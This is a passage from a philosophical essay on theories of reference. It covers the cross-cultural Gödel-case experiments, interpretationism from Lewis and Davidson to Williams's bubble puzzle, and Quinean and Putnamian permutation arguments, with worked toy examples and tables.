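The original Gödel question did better on this test than the others. The Gödel story drew 74% causal answers, compared with 49% for the matching tool story and 31% for the game story, so these participants did treat the name differently. But guessing would also produce about 49% causal answers. The percentage of causal answers to a Gödel question is therefore not a good estimate of how many people follow the causal theory. Toorman and Haukioja conclude that any cultural variation in such answers must be in something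 other than whether people assign reference causally.

### Usage and expertise

Genoveva Martí objected that the Gödel question tests people's theories about John's use of a name, when the relevant evidence is how they use names themselves. People can speak a language well and still have mistaken theories about it. Suppose a student answers that John is talking about Schmidt, but then tells a friend that Gödel was a thief. The student is using "Gödel" to refer to the man who stole the proof, as the causal theory predicts.

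Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, therefore tried to get people to use the names, a method called elicited production. They concluded that the results count decisively against classical description theories. They also gave American participants simple statements to judge. After reading a story in which Tsu Ch'ung Chih stole his discovery, 81% of those asked agreed that he "was a thief and a liar". Toorman and Haukioja got 84% in Britain with the same materials. Both figures are well above the 58% in the first study, but they can't be used to compare cultures in this respect because none of these participants were East Asian. The worry about repeating the story also applies to these results.

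Devitt also holds that expert judgements deserve more weight than those of laypeople. Philosophers of language have thought about many more cases, and in most subjects trained people notice more. But in physics or medicine, instruments and outcomes provide a check on the experts. If the only test of a theory of reference is whether it agrees with expert judgement, nothing comparable can show that the experts' judgement has improved. Usage could provide this check, which is a reason to study it directly.

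Machery and colleagues were harsher, writing that relying on philosophers' judgements without arguing that they are superior "smacks of narcissism in the extreme". They suspected that philosophy courses select students who already share the approved judgements and strengthen those judgements in the students who stay, so what philosophers call reflective intuitions might be "reinforced intuitions".

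### Learned judgements

If training can reinforce judgements about reference, perhaps it can also change them. Philosophers now readily accept Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth, that "water" already excluded XYZ before modern chemistry. They may have learned to say this from his essay and the discussion that followed. Stich had found that people outside philosophy often had no clear opinion about cases of this kind.

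Such a change would be easy to miss in ordinary life. A function that pairs "water" with H₂O and one that pairs it with H₂O or XYZ give the same truth value to every belief that people on Earth have had about what is in their rivers and cups, because none of it is XYZ. Children learning the word could not work out from samples which function their parents were using. The functions differ only over imaginary cases, which are the cases philosophers give their students the most practice with.

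The evidence for retraining is weak, though. Nearly all philosophers accept Kripke's verdict on Gödel, while only 58% of the Rutgers students did, but training, selection or real expertise could each explain the difference. Separating these explanations would require following the same people through their education. Retraining can also improve judgement. Students of probability learn to give up answers that once seemed obvious, and we can check that their new answers are better without relying on their teachers' approval, for example by seeing how often they win bets. A defender of the retrained judgement about water would need a similar independent standard.

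### What follows from variation

Some philosophers use a theory of reference as a premise in arguments about other subjects. Suppose psychologists found that nothing in our heads fits most of what people ordinarily think about beliefs. On a descriptive theory, the word "belief" would refer to nothing, and there would be no beliefs. On a causal theory, it might still refer to whatever states people had been talking about all along, and we would have been wrong about what those states are like. Whether beliefs exist would then seem to depend on which theory of reference is correct.

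Mallon, Machery and colleagues argue in *Against Arguments from Reference* that philosophers should give up arguments of this form. Theories of reference rest largely on intuitions, which vary between cultures and between individuals. If a theory allows for this variation by saying that terms refer in different ways for different people, then whether the argument concludes that beliefs exist depends on who is using the word "belief", which would be odd.

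This argument depends on how much of the case for a theory rests on intuitions that vary. Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, points out that the Gödel story is only one of Kripke's many arguments against the description theory, and sees little broader significance in the finding. Kripke's argument about what might have happened, for example, doesn't involve the Gödel story. In *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues reply to Devitt and other critics that most of the objections don't address their actual concerns. A fair test would also look for variation in judgements about the other cases. The lack of a difference in judgements about the Jonah stories suggests that the variation may not be general.

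In the Gödel experiment, students in Hong Kong and New Jersey read the same facts about the same speaker, John, and still gave different answers. If they understood the question in the same way, common sense does not supply a single interpretation function, even for names.

Letting John's community settle what his words refer to works for dialects, but American participants disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with anyone else. One could instead let each speaker's own dispositions settle it. Facts about John would then determine what he means by "Gödel", and his roommate might mean someone else by it. They could talk for years without noticing, since the causal and descriptive functions agree whenever the bearer of a name really did what people say he did. On this view reference is still determinate, but speakers don't all use the same function.

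Disagreement about reference doesn't show that the competing interpretation functions are equally good. People once disagreed about whether the earth moves, and some of them were right. Agreement wouldn't show that we should prefer the commonsense function either. Stich's challenge therefore depends only on the claim that this function is one among many, not on people actually disagreeing.

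## Choosing the interpretation that makes best sense of the whole agent

Interpretationism starts from the whole agent rather than from judgments about one name at a time, as in the Gödel experiments. On this view, a system has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation assigns to it, and a name refers to whatever that interpretation pairs it with. What the system believes and means therefore depends on what makes an interpretation best. If the standard is something like rationality, it might give us a reason to choose one interpretation function without relying on anyone's intuitions about Gödel.

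### From the physical facts to the mind

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, posed the problem with an imaginary man called Karl. We know everything about Karl as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what his particles are doing, his whole history, and how he would move if things were different. We know nothing yet about his mind. Given the physical facts, we have to "solve for the rest", which consists of Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same beliefs and desires as he would express them, and the truth conditions of his sentences.

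Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and he used the all-knowing interpreter to make that question vivid. He wasn't proposing a method for finding out what people think, and no real interpreter knows that much. He assumed that two Karls who were physically exactly alike could not differ in what they believe, desire or mean.

The link between the two sets of facts is our commonsense theory of persons, a mass of platitudes about how beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to one another, to perception and to behavior. Lewis drew six principles from it:

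- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in our opinion.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does, so that he takes the option with the highest expected utility.
- Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to try to utter sentences only when they are true, and expect this of each other.
- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the truth conditions of his sentences.
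- Manifestation: the sentences he is disposed to utter normally express what he believes.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis preferred to apply charity and rationalization first, treating Karl's speech as just more behavior to explain, and then to use truthfulness and generativity to find the truth conditions of Karl's sentences. For example, suppose Karl wants to say "Ionlay!" only when a lion is present, believes that his neighbors want the same, and, when he hears one of them say it, comes to believe that a lion is present. The sentence is then true if and only if a lion is present.

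Davidson's interpreter has less evidence because she is a stranger who can use only what speakers observably do, such as holding the sentence "Es regnet" true when it rains. His *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) explains that her evidence can't include detailed information about speakers' beliefs and intentions, so she must work out beliefs and meanings together. For example, if a man says there is a hippopotamus in his refrigerator, she can attribute this to odd beliefs or to an odd use of words. To narrow the choice, Davidson assumes that speakers are mostly right.

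Byrne points out in *Interpretivism* that holding a sentence true is already a state of mind, so this evidence isn't purely behavioral. Lewis suspected that Davidson's problem, taken by itself, has many very different solutions, because it relies so heavily on which sentences Karl accepts and neglects other behavior that shows what he believes, such as whether he picks up an umbrella when he says "Es regnet."

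Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He thought that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't settle what their parts refer to, and that several compromises may be equally good when no interpretation fits perfectly. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still differ about what Karl believes, desires or means by whole sentences. If somebody proved that two did, he would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints". This makes his view hard to refute, since any counterexample becomes a reason to look for another constraint. It also means we need some justification for each new constraint besides the fact that it gives the familiar answer.

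### Charity, humanity and rationality

In its simplest form, the principle of charity is to prefer the interpretation that gives an agent the most beliefs that we consider true. In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity, which is to attribute the beliefs and desires that we would have in the agent's place. The two principles lead to different interpretations of someone with misleading evidence.

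Suppose Mara speaks a language we don't know. We hear her say "pomo" of sixteen apples, and of four wax apples on a high shelf. She then takes down one of the wax apples, bites it, and says something we have good reason to translate as "not pomo". Does "pomo" apply only to apples, or to both apples and wax apples?

| Reading of "pomo" | True statements, out of 21 | Errors | Errors that we would have made in her place |
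|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| Apple or wax apple | 20 | 1 | 0 |

Simple charity favors the second reading because it makes more of Mara's statements true, but humanity favors the first. On the first reading, she mistakes a wax apple on a high shelf for a real one, as anyone might. On the second, she denies that the thing in her mouth is an apple or a wax apple just when she has the best evidence that it is one.

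A defender of charity could weigh errors instead of counting them, and so treat the denial as worse than the four mistakes. But it is worse because she had no excuse for it, so charity would then rely on the principle of humanity. Lewis's own principle of charity already takes such excuses into account. In his improved version, there must be some common method of learning from experience that would lead roughly from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. There must also be a common set of basic values that would lead roughly to our desires and to his, given what each of us believes.

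Dennett's standard is rationality, which he connects with prediction. In principle we can predict what a chess computer will do from its physics or its design, but in practice both are far too complicated. It is easier to adopt what he calls the intentional stance and treat the machine as a rational opponent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will do what is sensible given those beliefs and desires. By 1979 Dennett held that believing something is nothing more than having that belief in "the best (most predictive) interpretation", as Byrne quotes him.

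The principles of rationality and humanity support different interpretations when people predictably reason badly. For example, a gambler who sees a coin land heads five times might bet heavily on tails. Many of us would feel that tails was due, so the principle of humanity lets us attribute this belief to the gambler. The principle of rationality would favor a more reasonable belief, such as that somebody has rigged the coin to even out. But if the gambler does the same with every coin, "tails is due" will predict the bets better. Interpreting someone as being as rational as possible is therefore a different aim from predicting them as well as possible, even though Dennett used the first to achieve the second.

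### Using an outlook and measuring by it

Lewis anticipated the complaint that what Karl ought to believe is only our opinion, and replied, "Yes. Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This reply is fair but limited. A doctor judging a patient's health also has to rely on her own opinions, but she can be wrong, because health isn't defined by them.

Under the principle of humanity, though, the interpreter's psychology is part of the standard. What I would believe in Mara's place depends on how I reason, so an interpreter from another community who reasons differently may get a different result, even if we both apply the principle correctly. Lewis says we should attribute to Karl the errors that we "would have made, or should have made", given his evidence and training. The first phrase makes the standard depend on our psychology, but the second may not.

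The principle of humanity also helps less than it seems to in choosing among interpretation functions. In Thales's place, we would have believed that we were drinking water. By this principle, we should interpret his belief as we interpret our own, but that leaves open whether our own belief is about H₂O alone or about anything that is either H₂O or XYZ. Simple charity doesn't settle this either, because both functions make the same actual beliefs true.

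On another approach, someone has a belief if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute it to them. Byrne finds versions of this view in both Dennett and Davidson. Dennett's interpreter uses our everyday methods, but without lapses of attention or mistakes about the physical facts, while Davidson's starts from scratch.

Byrne thinks an account of belief fails if its interpreter is an ordinary person or a visiting anthropologist. Suppose you glimpse a rabbit on a walk through the woods, give no sign of having seen it, and soon forget it. You briefly believed there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who knew only your actual movements couldn't tell. She would have to know what you would have done in other circumstances, such as meeting a rabbit hunter on the path. An ordinary person or a visiting anthropologist wouldn't know this. Lewis avoids the objection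 because his physical facts include what the person being interpreted would have done, and because his account doesn't need an interpreter.

The ideal interpreter is also an idealized human being. We can define her as an idealized version of human beings as they actually are, so that what Mara believes wouldn't change if our habits of interpretation did. But this holds our outlook fixed without giving any reason to prefer it. Byrne also objects that the view seems to rule out believers whose language no human could interpret.

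### Why coherence is not enough

One way to keep the standard from depending on the interpreter is to require only that the agent be rational. In *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, Pautz distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Structural rationality is coherence, such as having consistent beliefs and taking the means to one's ends. Substantive rationality is responsiveness to reasons, including both evidence for beliefs and considerations that favor actions.

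Suppose an enemy throws a rock at Sally, an ancestor of ours who has no language, and she jumps out of the way. We naturally say that she thought it was coming at her and didn't want it to hit her. But we could also say that she thought it was flying away, wanted it to hit her, and believed that jumping aside would magically make it turn around and hit her. The second interpretation is coherent and explains the same jump, though it makes Sally substantively irrational, since she has no reason to believe in the magic or to want the pain.

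The bubble puzzle shows that the problem remains even if we take the contents of perception and action for granted. We therefore can't solve it just by objecting that the second interpretation ignores Sally's evidence, since she can see where the rock is going. Lewis sketched the puzzle in 1984, and Williams worked it out in detail in *Representational Scepticism* (2016).

In Williams's example, Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, and the notes fly up for him to catch. On the sensible interpretation, he thinks he lives in an ordinary universe and wants to be rich in it. On the bizarre one, he thinks that things are normal only in a "bubble" a few hundred miles across, wants to be rich there, and doesn't care whether he is rich in an ordinary universe. The numbers below are one way of filling in the example, assuming a void outside the bubble.

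| Possibility | Sensible: credence, value | Bizarre: credence, value |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, rich, ordinary universe | 0.49, 10 | 0.01, 0 |
| Hits, rich, void outside | 0.01, 0 | 0.49, 10 |
| Doesn't hit, poor, ordinary universe | 0.49, 0 | 0.01, 0 |
| Doesn't hit, poor, void outside | 0.01, 0 | 0.49, 0 |

According to evidential decision theory, the value of an act is the average value of the possibilities in which Karl performs it, weighted by how likely each is given that he does. On either interpretation, the value of hitting the seesaw is

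(0.49 × 10 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.50 = 9.8,

and the value of not hitting it is 0. So Karl should hit it, whichever interpretation we adopt.

Further evidence doesn't help, because the two possibilities in which Karl hits the seesaw agree about everything he could perceive or do, so anything he learns will rule out both or neither. Williams proved the general result that if we group together the possibilities that no perception or action of Karl's could tell apart, we can rearrange his credences and values within each group without changing which choices he is disposed to make, as long as the group keeps its total credence and average value.

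The proof needs more care if we use causal decision theory, which Lewis favored. This theory evaluates an act separately under each hypothesis about the background, such as "void outside", and weights the results by Karl's overall credence in each hypothesis. If we swap only the two possibilities in which he hits the seesaw, hitting it is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 instead of 9.8, so Lewis's original sketch fails under this theory. Swapping all the credences and values of one hypothesis with those of the other, as the table does, restores the value to 9.8.

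The size of the bubble depends on what we count as perception and action. If Karl perceives the stars themselves, the bubble has to include them, but if he perceives only his own sensations, it shrinks to Karl. In either case, coherence doesn't settle whether he has beliefs about anything outside the bubble. One could accept this and agree with the philosopher George Berkeley that there is nothing to think about beyond experience. Williams instead concludes from the puzzle that some constraint is missing.

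### Williams's appeal to reasons

In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, a summary of his 2020 book of the same name, Williams (2021) explains content in layers. Perceptions and intentions to move get their contents from biological function, roughly as a metal strip in a thermostat represents a temperature because its function is to bend at that temperature. Beliefs and desires then have whatever contents make the agent most rational, given those perceptions and intentions. Sentences get their contents from beliefs through social conventions.

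"Rational" here includes substantive rationality. Karl's experience gives him reason to expect the universe to carry on much as it does nearby, and no reason to expect a void beyond some boundary. The bizarre interpretation therefore makes him less reasonable, though equally coherent. Williams's theory allows people to be irrational, but says that the correct interpretation makes them no more irrational than it has to.

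*Reply to Critics* (Williams 2021) describes Imogen Dickie's objection about an agent in an unfriendly world. Sally sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do, but a demon is hitting them with a tennis racket on a whim. Williams had ruled out twisted interpretations of "red" because they assign properties unfit to explain anything, which would make Sally look like a poor reasoner. But redness explains nothing in the demon's world either. Dickie objects that Williams therefore has no reason to prefer the ordinary interpretation, although Sally is clearly thinking about the ball in front of her.

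Williams answers that Sally reasoned well from bad data. "All red balls turn upwards" was a good explanation of what she had seen, and a good explanation can be false. To defend this, he borrows Alvin Plantinga's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a properly functioning system that aims at truth and reliably reaches it in normal circumstances. He adds that circumstances are normal only if every property fit for explaining things actually explains something. This saves Sally's justification, since the demon's world isn't normal, but it depends largely on a definition of "normal" that Dickie has no obvious reason to accept.

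In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers thinks that Williams doesn't need substantive rationality. Suppose Sally's bubble extends for 100 meters and she can perceive that two things are one meter apart. If her thoughts inherit this content from perception, she can think about something well outside the bubble by putting 200 such distances end to end, and we can explain how she does this without appealing to a standard of good reasoning.

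Williams replies that perception may not supply the content so easily. We can define a deviant relation that holds between the same things as "one meter apart" inside the bubble but between different things outside it. Sally's perceptual state has presumably always responded to both relations, so its biological function may not distinguish them, even if we stretch the bubble to include the surroundings of all her ancestors. Williams doesn't claim to have proved this and admits that a better theory of perceptual content might help. Until there is one, Chalmers's solution assumes something it has to explain.

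Chalmers also doubts that substantive rationality is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. We can easily imagine people without any morals, and almost as easily people who expect the future to be unlike the past. It is much harder to imagine someone who can't follow the simplest deductions, or who never takes the means to their ends. This suggests that coherence matters more than substantive rationality for having a mind. But it doesn't refute Williams's theory, on which we should interpret someone as amoral or a bad learner if every other interpretation makes them even less rational.

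Pautz (2021) notes that Williams offers no master argument for making rationality part of what fixes content, but suggests a point in its favor. Someone in terrible pain tends to want it to stop, and this seems more than a coincidence. It makes sense if pain by its nature gives us a reason to want it to stop, and our desires by their nature tend to fit our reasons. Pautz therefore thinks conscious experience is an important source of reasons, which Williams neglects.

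Williams and Pautz both want interpretation to follow reasons, but they disagree about when experience provides them. One test case is an exact duplicate of Sally that forms by chance in a world with no other life and has an experience like that of seeing a tomato. Pautz's argument implies that the duplicate has a reason to believe that something round is there. Williams denies this, because nothing in her has acquired the function of detecting round things, but he admits that the opposite view takes effort to resist.

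Williams accepted another of Pautz's objections. His theory had required a separate inner state for each belief, so that it wouldn't attribute beliefs to a robot that acts like a person by looking up every response in an enormous table. Pautz imagined a twin of one of our ancestors with the same experiences and dispositions, but with a neural network that doesn't divide into such states. Surely the twin would still have beliefs. Williams now says that an interpretation should assign contents to whatever kind of structure the thinker has, whether it is more like sentences, maps or something else. The robot still doesn't count as having beliefs, because the structure of its look-up table is nothing like Sally's.

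### Can we say what is reasonable without saying what we find reasonable?

The rules of coherence can easily be stated without mentioning any community. Consistency and expected utility are matters of logic and arithmetic, and a community that ignored them would not change them. But the bubble puzzle shows that these rules allow too many interpretations, and the further standards needed to exclude the extra ones are harder to state neutrally.

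We can't use reliability to choose between the functions that Stich compares, because they make the same actual beliefs true. Reliability does look promising because whether a method of forming beliefs tends to produce true ones doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. But we would still have to specify the circumstances in which reliability counts, and the dispute over Sally and the demon shows how much can depend on them.

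Williams treats facts about what justifies what as basic in his theory. If there are such facts, a whole community could be wrong about them, and the standard doesn't depend on any community's opinions. But we still need to know the facts to apply the standard. For example, *Normative Reference Magnets* explains why the concept of moral wrongness keeps the same reference when moral opinions vary. The explanation relies on assumptions about what we morally ought to do, which people dispute at least as much as they dispute reference.

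In an interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions, Williams compares the problem to measuring length. One community measures a table in meters and gets 2, while another measures it in feet and gets 6.56. If neither mentions a unit, each may think its number is the table's true length. A theory of content could contain a similar arbitrary choice without anyone noticing. To check for one, Williams suggests asking what purpose we attribute beliefs for. A part of the theory is arbitrary if we could change it and still achieve that purpose.

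Williams thinks rationality passes this test. We attribute beliefs partly to find people we can inquire and act with by exchanging reasons, and this only works with people who respond to reasons. Someone who is right by pure luck is a much less useful partner. But Williams allows that other purposes would support other standards. If we only want to predict what someone will do, we may not care whether they respond to reasons.

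The argument also doesn't settle whose standard for good reasons we should use. The members of some community might all expect tails after a run of heads. They could offer one another the run as a reason to expect tails, accept it, and plan together on that basis. Their standard would help them find partners just as ours helps us, so the purpose of finding partners gives each community grounds for using its own standard. We could object that they will lose their bets, but that objection appeals to success rather than to the purpose of exchanging reasons.

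The gap is wider for minds unlike ours, possibly including some AI systems. Williams says that our theories of justification are designed for human beings and often rely on assumptions about how we think. To interpret an alien mind, we would need either a theory of rationality for that kind of mind or an abstract theory of rationality without such assumptions. He acknowledges that we currently have neither.

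## How alternative reference schemes are built

The bizarre interpretation of Karl changed his beliefs and desires together, so that they still led to the same actions. An easier way to build a rival to the commonsense function is to change only the reference scheme and leave the system's inner states, its behavior and the rule of composition as they are. Sometimes the changes in what words refer to cancel out, and every sentence keeps its truth condition. Otherwise, some sentences become true in different circumstances. Philosophers have used both kinds of rival, but the two kinds support different conclusions.

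### Moving the names and the predicates together

Suppose "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "the Taj Mahal" refers to Billy. If we changed nothing else, "Billy is running" would be false, since buildings don't run. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, therefore changes the predicate too. He gives everything an image: Billy's image is the Taj Mahal, the Taj Mahal's image is Billy, and everything else is its own image. "Is running" now applies to the images of running things. So if Billy is running, the predicate applies to the Taj Mahal, and "Billy is running" is true.

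Quine called a mapping of this kind a proxy function. *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* (Reynolds, 1994) quotes his definition, which requires the mapping to be one-to-one and explicit, meaning that whenever we can specify an object we can also specify its image. The image may be a very different sort of thing from the object. Quine liked to replace each physical object with the region of space and time it occupies. A course handout, *Ontological relativity II* (2019), replaces each object with the rest of the world, so that "Harry" refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" applies to whatever is left of the world when we remove a tall thing. Putnam made the argument famous in 1981 using permutations, which are one-to-one mappings of a collection of objects onto itself.

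We can try this on the toy system from the beginning. Let *f* map the kettle to the lamp, the lamp to the radio and the radio to the kettle. Under the new scheme, *a* refers to the lamp, *b* to the radio and *c* to the kettle. *F* used to apply to the kettle and the lamp, so it now applies to their images, the lamp and the radio. *G* used to apply only to the kettle, so it now applies only to the lamp. *Fa* is still true, because *F* applies to the lamp, and *Fc* is still false, because *F* doesn't apply to the kettle. The other four sentences keep their truth values too.

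To prove that this always works, again let *r* be the original scheme, *n* any name and *P* any predicate. Let *E* be the set of things *P* applies to under *r*, and *f*(*E*) the set of their images under *f*. In the new scheme, *n* refers to *f*(*r*(*n*)) and *P* applies to the members of *f*(*E*).

- Suppose *Pn* is true under the original scheme. Then *r*(*n*) is in *E*, so its image is in *f*(*E*), and *Pn* is true under the new scheme.
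- Suppose *Pn* is true under the new scheme. Then *f*(*r*(*n*)) is in *f*(*E*), so it is the image of some object in *E*. Since *f* is one-to-one, that object can only be *r*(*n*). So *r*(*n*) is in *E*, and *Pn* is true under the original scheme.

The second half of the proof fails if two objects share an image. If *f* moved both the kettle and the radio to the lamp, *c* would refer to the lamp, and *F* would apply to it because it is the kettle's image. *Fc* would then be true even though the radio is cold.

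Longer sentences also keep their truth values. The truth value of a negation or conjunction depends only on the truth values of its parts, which haven't changed. "Everything is *F*" keeps its truth value because every object on the table is the image of exactly one object on the table, so *F* has an exception under the new scheme if and only if it had one before. A predicate for a relation, such as "is heavier than", applies to a pair of images whenever it applied to the original pair. Identity stays the same, since two images are the same object only if the originals were. Williams mentions Tarski's proposal that a word is logical if no permutation changes what it stands for.

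There are *n*! ways to permute *n* objects. The three objects in the table therefore have 3! = 6 permutations. One of these leaves every object in place, so the original scheme has five alternatives of this kind. Ten objects have 3,628,800 permutations, and seventy have more than 10¹⁰⁰.

### The same truth condition in every possible state

So far we have preserved only truth values. To preserve truth conditions as well, the new scheme must assign a property to *F* rather than a list of objects.

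We call an object hot* in a given state of the table if and only if the object that *f* maps to it is hot in that state. So the lamp is hot* when the kettle is hot, the radio is hot* when the lamp is hot, and the kettle is hot* when the radio is hot. We define red* in the same way, and let *F* stand for being hot* and *G* for being red*.

| Sentence | Original scheme | Permuted scheme | True in any state where |
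|---|---|---|---|
| *Fa* | The kettle is hot | The lamp is hot* | The kettle is hot |
| *Fb* | The lamp is hot | The radio is hot* | The lamp is hot |
| *Fc* | The radio is hot | The kettle is hot* | The radio is hot |
| *Ga* | The kettle is red | The lamp is red* | The kettle is red |
| *Gb* | The lamp is red | The radio is red* | The lamp is red |
| *Gc* | The radio is red | The kettle is red* | The radio is red |

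*Fa* is true in the same 32 of the 64 possible states under both schemes. In general, the permuted scheme makes *Pn* true in *w* if and only if *f*(*r*(*n*)) is the image of something that has the property *r*(*P*) in *w*. Because *f* is one-to-one, this holds if and only if *r*(*n*) has *r*(*P*) in *w*, which is the original truth condition.

The mapping may also differ from one possible world to another. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) describes Putnam's example of the sentence "A cat is on a mat". In worlds with both a cat on a mat and a cherry on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees. In worlds with a cat on a mat but no cherry on a tree, the words apply to cats and mats as usual. In all other worlds, Putnam uses quarks in the reinterpretation to make the sentence false. The sentence is therefore true in exactly the worlds where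 a cat is on a mat, although in many of them it is about cherries. The example covers only one sentence, and Putnam gave a formal proof to cover the rest of the language.

Williams shows that a permuted scheme can also accommodate English tenses, adverbs and words like "necessarily", using the formal framework that Lewis developed in *General Semantics*. In that framework, the adverb "slowly" stands for a function that takes the meaning of "runs" and returns the meaning of "runs slowly". Under the permuted scheme, it stands for the function that takes the permuted meaning of "runs" and returns the permuted meaning of "runs slowly". Williams adjusts every other kind of expression in the same way, except that he leaves the values of whole sentences alone. Words then combine just as they did before, and sentences keep their original values.

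The proof doesn't require an object's image to exist at the same time as the object, or even to be actual, so a permuted scheme could make all our names refer to things that do not exist. The permutation can also change from one day to the next. "London" might refer to London in one conversation and to Paris in the next, while every sentence containing it keeps the same truth condition. Williams suggests that this may be harder to accept than the original result, since we usually assume that a name still refers to what it did when we last used it.

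### Two ways to resist

One could object that "the kettle is hot" and "the lamp is hot*" describe different facts, even if they are true in the same possible states. Some philosophers think a sentence expresses a structure with parts. On this view, the first sentence expresses a structure containing the kettle and the property of being hot, while the second expresses one containing the lamp and the property of being hot*. Because these structures differ, a permuted scheme changes what sentences express.

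Williams accepts this but thinks it only moves the problem, because we would now have to explain why someone's belief has the kettle, rather than the lamp, as a part. If we rely only on how beliefs and desires lead to choices, as in Lewis's account of Karl, we can't distinguish beliefs that are true in exactly the same possibilities. A causal theory might do better, for example if states of affairs involving the kettle, and not their permuted counterparts, cause people to say "the kettle is hot". But that would add a constraint on reference beyond the truth conditions of sentences.

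Reynolds raises a different objection, to Quine's claim that the evidence for translating a language supports a permuted scheme and the ordinary one equally well. Suppose *f* moves London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon and the moon to London. The permuted scheme then translates "London is foggy" as something like "Everest is the image of a foggy thing". If you become convinced that Mount Everest never existed and then see fog from a window in London, you will still accept "London is foggy", but you will no longer accept the translation. So the same evidence doesn't support both sentences.

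We could stipulate that London's image is Everest if Everest exists, and London otherwise. Reynolds replies that the translation still allows inferences that the original doesn't. From "London is foggy" people infer that something is London and that something is foggy, but they don't infer that anything is London's image. This is a good objection to Quine, who holds that the only evidence is evidence about whole sentences. It doesn't affect the proof, because a sentence can keep its truth condition even if a reader wouldn't recognize that condition restated in terms of Everest.

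### Schemes that change truth conditions

If we reassign the names but not the predicates, the changes no longer cancel out. Let *a* refer to the lamp while *G* still stands for being red. *Ga* is then true if and only if the lamp is red. The lamp is white, so a true sentence has become false. Stich similarly points out that some function pairs the first component of the belief that Thales drank water with another ancient figure. If that figure is Anaximander, say, the belief is true* if and only if Anaximander drank water.

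Stich's scheme that pairs "water" with H₂O or XYZ changes which kind a word refers to, instead of which person. The wider kind makes it easier for the belief about Thales to be true*, but harder for a negative belief. In a passage that Miščević quotes, Stich considers the belief that there is no water on the sun, which is true* only if the sun contains neither H₂O nor XYZ. We could build any number of similar schemes by replacing XYZ with another substance.

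The Jonah scheme changes the rule for assigning bearers to names. It ignores the history of the name, so "Jonah" refers* to Samues, who best fits the story. This rule affects many names at once. For example, "Gödel" would refer* to Schmidt in the story that Machery and colleagues told their students.

Miščević notes that schemes can give descriptions any weight from none to all. Suppose the story makes five claims about its hero, of which one is true of the original Jonah and four are true of Samues. Let *d* be the weight of the description and 1 − *d* the weight of the name's origin. Jonah then scores (1 − *d*) + *d*/5, and Samues scores 4*d*/5. The scores are equal at *d* = 0.625, so "Jonah" refers* to Jonah when *d* is lower and to Samues when it is higher. This is only one simple way to combine the two factors, but it gives a different rule for each of the infinitely many values of *d*.

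Pruss (2018), in *World shuffling and quantifiers*, gives a more systematic method, permuting possible worlds and leaving objects alone. In the toy system, we can swap the state in which the kettle is hot and nothing else is hot or red with the state in which the radio is hot and nothing else is hot or red. In each of these two states, *F* now applies to exactly the objects that are hot in the other, and all the remaining states stay as they were. *Fa* is then true in a state where only the radio is hot and false in one where only the kettle is. All six sentences keep their actual truth values, because the actual state of the table wasn't one of the two we swapped. The logical relations between sentences also stay the same. A scheme can therefore match ours on which sentences are actually true and which follow from which, but still assign different truth conditions.

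A rival function could also agree with the commonsense one about everything except one person's belief about when a flight leaves.

### Ten beliefs under three functions

Since each function assigns its own truth values, the proportion of true beliefs in a set can differ from the proportion of true* beliefs. To see how the two can move in opposite directions, imagine a woman called Nora with the ten beliefs below. Suppose that the original Jonah was a farmer who owned a vineyard and never left his village, while Samues owned no vineyard, went to sea, spent time inside a great fish and preached in Nineveh. Suppose also that a distant moon called Orro has lakes and clouds of XYZ but no H₂O.

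The "best fit" function maps "Jonah" to whoever best fits the traditional story, whatever Nora comes to think of it. The "wide water" function maps "water" to H₂O or XYZ. Both otherwise agree with the commonsense function, which we take to be causal.

| Nora's belief | Commonsense: true? | Best fit: true*? | Wide water: true*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jonah was inside a great fish | No | Yes | No |
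| 2. Jonah preached in Nineveh | No | Yes | No |
| 3. Jonah went to sea | No | Yes | No |
| 4. Jonah owned a vineyard | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5. Jonah is dead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. The lakes of Orro contain water | No | No | Yes |
| 7. The clouds of Orro contain water | No | No | Yes |
| 8. Rain on Earth contains water | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Thales drank water | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10. Nineveh was a city | Yes | Yes | Yes |
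| **Total** | **5** | **7** | **7** |

Nora now reads a historian who has traced the name "Jonah" to the farmer, and she replaces beliefs 1 to 3 with their negations. Or she might talk to a chemist who has samples from Orro, and replace beliefs 6 and 7 with their negations.

| Nora's beliefs | True | True* (best fit) | True* (wide water) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| After the historian only | 8 | 4 | 10 |
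| After the chemist only | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| After both | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The historian raises the share of Nora's beliefs that are true from 50% to 80%, but lowers the share that are true* under the best fit function from 70% to 40%. The chemist also makes more of her beliefs true, but makes fewer of them true* under the wide water function. After she listens to both, all ten of her beliefs are true, but neither alternative function makes all ten true*.

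Replacing a belief with its negation reverses its truth value under each of these functions, so two functions' scores move in the same direction if both gave the belief the same truth value, and in opposite directions if they didn't. In the passage that Miščević quotes, Stich says that increasing the percentage of true beliefs will often decrease the percentage of true* ones. The example shows that this can happen, but how often depends on how often people revise beliefs to which the functions give different truth values. A person who had never heard of Jonah or Orro could correct hundreds of mistakes and improve all three scores.

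### Which arguments the schemes can support

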